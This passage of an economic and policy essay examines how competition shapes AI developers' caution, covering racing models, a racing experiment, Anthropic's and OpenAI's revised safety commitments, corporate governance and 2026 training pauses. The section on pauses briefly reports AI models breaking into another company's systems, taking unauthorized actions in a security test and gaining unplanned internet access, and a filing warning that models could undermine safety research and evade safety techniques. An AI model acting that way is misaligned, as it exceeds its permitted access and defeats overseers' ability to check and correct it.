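| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

These results bear on Dafoe's dispute with the critic who blamed unsafe AI entirely on harm to third parties. In Gan's model, both that kind of harm and the contest make developers hurry, and neither alone explains much of the racing. But the only third parties in the model are the other developers. If Gan also counted the public's losses, developers would be ignoring far more of the harm, and the contest would explain a smaller share of the racing.

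### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also models a case where one of the three developers must hold down its research share while the other two respond freely. The last column below follows from his formulas for arrival dates and the contest, and does not appear in his table.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
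|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | about 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | about 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | about 19% |

A developer acting alone achieves less than a third of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. If the numbers were right, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57% would still be an extraordinary achievement for one company.

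A developer that slows down alone loses much of its chance of winning the prize but little of its expected profit. At a 10% research share, its chance of winning falls from 33% to 19%. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected profit falls by only a percent or two, because everyone's chance of surviving to collect a payoff rises from 25% to 32%. The owners might reasonably accept this trade. Market selection would still favour the rivals, because it does not reward a company for averting catastrophes.

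Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord has no provisions on speed, so in the model every developer still has the same reason to hurry. It could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the developers would respond by raising their research share to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan's model does not cover how well audits catch problems, so it may miss much of what the accord is meant to do.

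### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adds his own assumptions about how fast computing power grows, how much the prize is worth and how the danger divides between having a powerful system and moving to a stronger one. He calls the result an illustrative scenario.

The 50% research share deserves particular suspicion because Gan assumes it rather than deriving it from developers' incentives, then sets κ at whatever value makes racing developers choose it. Discounting and the shared hazard justify racing only up to a threshold of 0.75% a month, so the contest has to supply the remaining 7.5% by construction, as Gan acknowledges. The result is also sensitive to the size of the prize. If the prize were worth a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with κ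 unchanged, racing developers would put only 8% of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 49%.

The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes developers settle on 50%. A shorter period has the same total danger in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous. A developer that slows down spends more time exposed to that greater monthly danger, so delay loses much of its value. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead, developers facing a 9- or 12-month period race as fast as the model allows.

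The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because developers would then put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize to win. In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%, which is below that threshold. Gan reasonably replies that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk. But if the researchers' figure were also right for a full-speed takeoff, the contest would not be needed to explain why developers hurry.

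The treatment of customers may matter more for real companies, because Gan's model does not count revenue earned during the takeoff period. A real company that cuts research can use the freed chips to serve customers, and the income would offset part of its loss. Extra safety work in the model takes chips away from customers without any loss to the developer, whereas a real company would lose sales. The model therefore probably overstates how much a developer loses by slowing research and understates how much it loses by doing more safety work.

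### When rivals can respond

Gan's developers choose a speed once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Danger exists only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms care only about profit, which grows at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

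A firm that races moves faster than safety by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both kept pace with safety. If the rival will race regardless, a firm's own extra speed adds more to its profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because slowing down would not slow the rival. When the hazard from racing is below the lower of these two numbers, both firms are better off racing than if both slowed down, and they cannot sustain a slower pace. When it is above the higher number, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. When it is between the two, racing and restraint are both self-enforcing, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

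Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½. The two limits are 0.5 and 1, so the hazard of 0.9 is in the middle range. A firm that is slightly ahead slows to the pace of safety and lets its rival catch up. If the rival also slows, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short spell of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The leader loses only 1.5% by slowing down alone, but that is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

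This counts against the claim that competition must destroy caution. In the model, neither firm's owner has a conscience, yet both firms may hold back for as long as they stay in business. In the middle range, though, a cautious developer's success depends more on how its rival reacts than on what the developer itself does.

The rival can react only to what it sees. If each firm sees the other's models only when they go on sale, some months after development, a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. For much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models.

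That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. But in their 2013 model, teams that learn how close the contest is can respond only by cutting safety. When firms can respond over time, each can also use information to check that the other is still holding back.

An earlier model by the same two economists makes slowing down riskier, because a firm that stops can never start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers dangers high enough that each firm would stop if its rival did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which the risk of going on outweighs the profit from pulling further ahead. If they find out slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops, and if trust is low enough,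 they always race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can backfire, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks don't commit either company to anything, and a company that meant to race would have reason to say the same.

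### More competitors

In most of these models, the danger grows as developers are added. In Gan's calibration, two racing developers put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three developers the risk is 75%, and with four or five it is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion while holding the industry's total resources fixed. When those resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed instead of safety.

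They also find that above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects winning to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained why in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Under those conditions, a cautious developer that left the race would give up its chance of winning and remain just as exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

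When there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each one more resources makes the race faster but also safer, because the extra money helps developers to be careful. Above that number, the extra money makes the outcome more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough. With three developers, the prize must be worth more than three times what each developer would have without it, and Gan's baseline is exactly at that limit. With four developers, it must be worth more than eight times as much, and below that the rivals speed up. The models therefore leave open whether rivals would slow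 down or speed up, and a developer that hopes to lead by example needs to know how much its rivals think winning is worth.

A developer that releases second may also benefit from seeing what goes wrong for the first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the benefits of moving first can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments. None of the other models includes this benefit of waiting, so they may overstate how much a developer loses by a short delay.

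### A race between volunteers

All these results assume that developers calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar position. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5.

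Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it earned 2.4 points if the other player chose Safe and 2 if the other chose Unsafe, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 or 0.6, respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

At the end of the game, a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Even with a 90% maximum, a single Unsafe choice could be very profitable. In a nine-round game against someone who always played Safe, it would win the whole prize instead of half, with a 10% risk of a setback.

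Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Players who were more willing to gamble in a separate task were not significantly more likely to choose Unsafe.

The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this estimate barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step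 behind slightly lowered the estimated odds. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore a stronger claim than the data support.

This laboratory game gives some evidence that people don't have to be reckless to behave unsafely. It cannot show how much unsafe conduct competition causes, because every player had a rival. Unlike frontier developers, the volunteers had no boards, investors, regulators or months to think. The largest difference is in who bears the risk. A player who chose Unsafe risked only their own winnings, while a frontier developer that cuts corners also puts its rivals and the public at risk. The developer therefore has less reason to be careful than the volunteers did, at least as far as its own profits are concerned.

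## How competition changes the cautious developer itself

The volunteers in that experiment could choose Safe in one round and Unsafe in the next without leaving the game. Similarly, a company can relax its safety rules over several years as competition increases, while keeping its name, founders and customers. If its market share also stays the same, the whole change in the formula that separates selection from adaptation is in *p*, the company's own precaution.

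Promises about future conduct are especially vulnerable. The expected cost of a promise to pause is the probability that something triggers it, multiplied by the loss if that happens. Suppose that pausing while competitors continue would cost a developer 20% of its value. If there is a 2% chance that a dangerous capability triggers the pause in the next year, the promise has an expected cost of 0.4% of the company's value. If the chance rises to 40%, the expected cost rises to 8%. The owners may care about safety as much as before, but the promise now has twenty times the expected cost, which gives them more reason to weaken it.

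### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a public commitment (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths, and required stricter safeguards as models reached each new level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy's most notable part as a commitment to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever the company could not meet its own requirements. It also said Anthropic was adopting these rules "unilaterally".

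Anthropic had promised to stop at a limit it had not yet defined, because it had not yet written the safeguards for the most dangerous models. It promised to write them before its models reached the level just below, and warned that they might require solving open research problems.

The first relaxations had little to do with rivals. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this trigger with a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought that the capability, at the level it had first considered, required those safeguards. The same revision tightened another rule by requiring Anthropic to make the case that a model was far from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. The main promise remained in May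 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

The February 2026 revision removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that some of these measures had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.

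Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It promises no delay if a close competitor is careless, which is the situation the pessimistic argument is about. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, still lists the appendix containing these promises.

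The first promise resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, but Anthropic's policy sets a higher minimum level of care. The company says it will keep its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

### Whether competition explains the revision

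Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

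Chris Painter, policy director at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, read an early draft of the revision, and his comments support the first reason. He told TIME that Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

Neither uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous nor the difficulty of building safeguards is enough to explain why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Uncertainty is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had treated it that way by applying stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The old policy also required a developer that couldn't build the safeguards to stop. The difficulty of building them is a reason to rewrite the policy only if stopping is unacceptable, and Anthropic's argument against stopping depends on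 its competitors.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of the technology, and careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Kaplan made the same point when he spoke to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead". The argument concerns public safety, so it could be right even though it suits Anthropic commercially. Gan's model gives it little support, because one developer's near-total restraint still cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But the model leaves out the research and political influence that a developer might lose by falling behind. Anthropic's argument holds only if that loss does more harm than the restraint prevents.

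Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It had introduced its existing safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. The change was therefore a response to pressure it expected, and market data would not have shown a problem. New evidence about testing probably explains why the old thresholds needed revision, but competition better explains why Anthropic replaced them with a weaker promise.

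The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025, when the promise was still in force, and $380 billion when it dropped the promise. The newsletter does not claim that the valuation caused the change. These figures count against the idea that money protects caution, because Anthropic was much richer when it gave up the promise than when it made it. They fit the expected-cost calculation better, since Anthropic's models had also come much closer to the thresholds.

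According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new, more flexible system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the myth, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens. A company that drops a binding rule as breaking it becomes more tempting loses the protection the rule was meant to provide.

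A weaker promise does not prove that Anthropic takes fewer precautions. The new policy added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The company judged its own success, and it had chosen goals it considered achievable. Meeting such a goal is evidence of continuing safety work, but it doesn't show what the company would do if being cautious meant falling behind.

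### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its own safety rules ten months before Anthropic's revision. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

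The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more system adds. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help. This argument is reasonable for misuse if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system would add to the danger from the first.

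The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is also fairly weak. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the requirement. OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then be the only substantial restraint.

Anthropic also allows itself to use the marginal risk argument, but with a different check. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

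A rival's release would put commercial pressure on OpenAI and also give it evidence of what malicious users can already obtain, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of evidence. But OpenAI had not confirmed any such release when it wrote the provision, so it was preparing for competition.

OpenAI's changes of corporate form have a simpler explanation, which is that it needed investors' money. In 2019 the nonprofit needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a subsidiary that could take outside investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In December 2024 OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional shares in return for the larger sums it now needed. Under an agreement announced the following March, SoftBank could reduce its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure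 by the end of the year. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns.

None of these reasons involved new findings about risk. OpenAI moved towards an ordinary corporate structure so that it could raise enough money to stay at the frontier. It had planned to go further and end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan in May 2025, partly because of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint its board.

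### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, in October 2026. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as saying that it will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but that other measures to slow development must apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

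The filing presents safety as a commercial handicap mainly where it leads to conflict with customers. The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case. Anthropic also discusses the data-retention rules for its Fable model, and Mowshowitz lists these rules among the difficulties behind the company's slower third quarter.

Anthropic describes another danger that could weaken its caution without anyone deciding to relax a rule. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Nolan reports a warning in the filing that misaligned models could undermine this work. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. A developer that automates its research to keep up with rivals may therefore know less about how safe its models are, even if it spends as much on precaution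 as before.

Anthropic's chief executive gives a more flattering account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (Amodei, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

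The two documents have different audiences. Investors want to hear that the company will keep up with its competitors, while employees and safety advocates want to hear that it will make sacrifices. A company faces serious legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the S-1 is probably the better guide to what Anthropic was prepared to promise. It is less reliable for predicting what the company would do, since within five weeks Amodei announced a delay that did not depend on any competitor.

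In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support tools for slowing it jointly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories have an interest in blaming competition for their employers' conduct, but so many work for rival companies that the statement is hard to dismiss as one firm's excuse.

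### How much slack the money provides

Anthropic seems to have plenty of financial slack. By the time of the filing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in adjusted operating profit.

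But Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which is about six times its cash and almost twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Unless the payments are spread over a very long period, it can make them only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money.

Cash can pay for a short pause much more easily than for a long one. During a pause of several weeks, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and pay its staff from its reserves. If it fell a year behind, it might lose the growth it needs to pay for its chips. Its chip contracts commit it to spending that assumes this growth, so its reserves give it less slack than they otherwise would.

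Selling shares to the public raises cash that shareholders cannot demand back. It also gives the company a share price that changes daily, which matters to employees who hold shares and to investors who might fund more computing power. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues that investors once paid extra for a developer focused on safety, but should now treat safety as a constraint on the business. If most investors agreed, caution would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic, even though no shareholder could order the company to be less careful.

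### Who can block a change of course

The founders have the strongest protection against shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of some of the directors. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, however many ordinary shares they buy. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

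The share protects whatever the founders decide. It would help them resist investors who objected to a pause or, equally, end a pause that other shareholders wanted to continue. It cannot stop customers from leaving or competitors from releasing better models. It also doesn't change the founders' own belief that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, which seems to have mattered most in the 2026 revision.

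The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide an independent check. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and a separate class of shares generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Through that board, they could replace a chief executive who abandoned the company's mission.

The trust has much less control over particular safety decisions. Under the 2026 scaling policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, which has no separate veto. A risk report needs the trust's approval when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, but executives decide on other reports and inform the trust afterwards.

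With the listing, Anthropic introduced the founders' controlling share and a class of employee shares that vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads this as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust would gain control once enough founders had left, but Mowshowitz considers it a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The listing has therefore protected Anthropic from its new shareholders partly by strengthening the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check.

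OpenAI's history shows that formal authority may achieve little. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run a frontier developer without staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they tried to stop a model that most employees wanted to release.

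Employees can also push a company toward caution, although the most cautious ones may leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI, taking their concerns and a group of like-minded colleagues with them. Such departures can make a company less cautious even if nobody who stays changes their mind, and none of Anthropic's share classes prevents this.

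Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to be careful. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director can cite that duty to support a costly delay in releasing a model. But the law does not specify how much weight each interest should receive, so releasing the model without delay is also compatible with the duty.

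Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Members of the public cannot, even if they are the ones at risk. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of a private company's shares, but $2 million worth is enough if the company is listed. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% would have cost about $19 billion, so the listing makes a lawsuit possible for many more investors. They could sue because they think the company is reckless or too careful. Either way, courts would usually defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

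### Pauses that the companies chose to make

Despite these pressures, both companies paused some of their most important work in the second half of 2026. Nolan describes the first two pauses below, and OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training a new model.

| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Trigger |
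|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some AI training | Two weeks | Its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorized actions by a model in a British government security test |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
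| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | None, according to Amodei |

The first three pauses followed incidents, so new evidence can make developers more cautious even in a close contest. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing for stock market listings worth about a trillion dollars when they announced the two summer pauses. Each also lost less ground to the other because both had paused. Nolan thought the companies were competing to seem more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

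These pauses were probably in the companies' own interest too. A developer whose models attack another company can face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulators. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop after a visible failure, but much weaker evidence that it will stop for a danger that has not yet caused one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

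Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary caution, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it follows people's intentions and values). Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security, after moving dozens of technical staff in recent months. Some of this work also has commercial value, since customers want a model that follows instructions and a stolen model would help competitors.

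Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although they think this is a slight underestimate.

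The six-week delay gains only an estimated 2 to 3 days because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that later models will use. The estimate does not count any benefit from better security or alignment work during the six weeks. If that work succeeds, the delay could reduce risk by much more than the estimate suggests.

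The same estimate implies that Anthropic gave up very little in the race to the most powerful systems. In Gan's formula for the commercial prize, the chance of winning for a developer with two equal rivals would fall from 33% to 31% if it arrived six weeks late, and by less than a fifth of a percentage point if it arrived three days late. Anthropic may lose more in ordinary sales, because its next model will probably reach customers weeks later. If the delay set all of the company's revenue growth back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower, assuming the third quarter's growth rate of 45%. The actual loss should be much smaller because existing models remain on sale, unless customers who leave for a rival don't come back.

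Investors did not punish the company. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 in the listing earlier that month, and they had fallen below that price the week before the announcement. After the announcement, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This counts against the view that public shareholders will immediately penalize caution. But it does not show that they reward it, because some investors may have been buying on weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and others may have judged that the delay would cost very little.

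Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. Yet Lifland estimated that it would slow the technology more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. By that estimate, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

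The 14-day waiting period restricts research but lets Anthropic sell the new model. It may therefore cost the company little revenue at first, while slowing the work that Anthropic tells investors it must complete to keep up with rivals. The company has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

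## When customers pay for caution

If the AI chatbot on a travel agency's website gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose customers or face a fine. The agency therefore has a reason to pay more for an AI model that makes fewer such mistakes. If enough businesses pay more for this reason, a cautious developer earns a safety premium, which could offset what it loses by being careful.

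*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the travel agency to introduce an economic model of how much safety this incentive produces.

### How safety pays in Tsoy's model

One developer sells access to its AI model to several businesses that compete with one another. They act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each business bargains separately with the developer over the fee for access.
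3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to do itself, for instance with its own data.
4. The businesses decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone maximizes profit at each step, knowing the results of the earlier ones. The cost to a business of producing one unit is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*n*_eff)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI model and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when the AI model has had only its basic safety training. The amount of useful safety data is *n*_eff, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as that amount grows. Suppose *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.10 and β is 0.5. With one unit of safety data, the cost is 0.40. With four units it falls to 0.35, and with sixteen only to 0.325.

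The amount of useful data a business has is *n*_eff = *k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ, where *k* is the business's own data, *n* is the developer's, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well general data carry over to a particular job. If ρ is 0.5, the business alone could reach four units of useful data by collecting three, whereas the developer alone would have to collect fifteen. But the developer's data benefit every customer, so if both pay the same for data, the developer is the cheaper source once it has more than five customers.

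### Competition among the customers

Now take two businesses whose products are partial substitutes, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each one's output, per unit of market size, is

*q* = (1.5 − 2*c*_own + 0.5*c*_rival)/3.75

and its profit is *q*², before it pays for any safety training. The costs here include a fee for each use of the AI model.

| | First business's profit | Second business's profit |
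|---|---|---|
| Both have a cost of 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| Only the first cuts its cost to 0.35 | 0.0711 | 0.0544 |
| Both cut their cost to 0.35 | 0.0676 | 0.0676 |

If only one business cuts its costs, its profit rises by 0.0135, partly because it takes sales from its rival. If both cut their costs, each gains only 0.0100. Suppose each must spend 0.012 on the safety work that produces the cut. The work pays for itself whether or not the rival does it too, so both do it, and each ends up with a profit of 0.0556, less than the 0.0576 it started with. Competition leads them to invest more in safety than is good for their joint profits.

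Safety lowers a business's costs here, so a business needs more of it to get ahead, whereas in the races between developers, competitors get ahead by cutting it. When costs fall by 0.05, prices fall by 0.03, from 0.64 to 0.61, so most of the benefit goes to the businesses' own customers.

Businesses can invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit and still invest too little for society. Tsoy calculates the investment that would maximize "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains to profits. With substitutability (β) at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas put the two businesses' safety investment about 21% above the level that maximizes industry profit, but about 17% below the level that maximizes market welfare. At this β, investment exceeds the welfare level only when at least eight businesses compete. Even then, each business invests about 36% less than it would with a single rival, because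 its profits are smaller and it has less to gain from lower costs.

### Why the developer may still do too little

The developer pays for safety work before it bargains with customers, so it can't recover the money by refusing to deal with one of them. The bargaining only divides the value a customer gets from the AI model. Suppose some safety work would cost the developer 8 and save its customers 10 in total, for an industry gain of 2. If the developer and customers bargain equally well, the developer receives only 5 of the 10 and loses 3, so it doesn't do the work. The customers as a group would be willing to cover that loss, but each one bargains alone.

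The shortfall can be large. Suppose a developer charges eight customers flat subscriptions, has the same bargaining power as they do, and pays the same price for data. If ρ is 0.5 and each customer also collects more than two units of its own, the developer collects 3 units of safety data, a fifth of the 15 that would be best for the industry. Charging per use instead lowers the developer's investment further.

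When a developer invests too little in safety, customers who do their own training make up the shortfall, so the underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the final product less safe. The developer's choice matters more when customers do no training, as is probably usual for small businesses that rent a frontier model. If two such customers pay flat subscriptions, the developer invests less than would be best for the industry unless it can capture at least three quarters of the value it creates.

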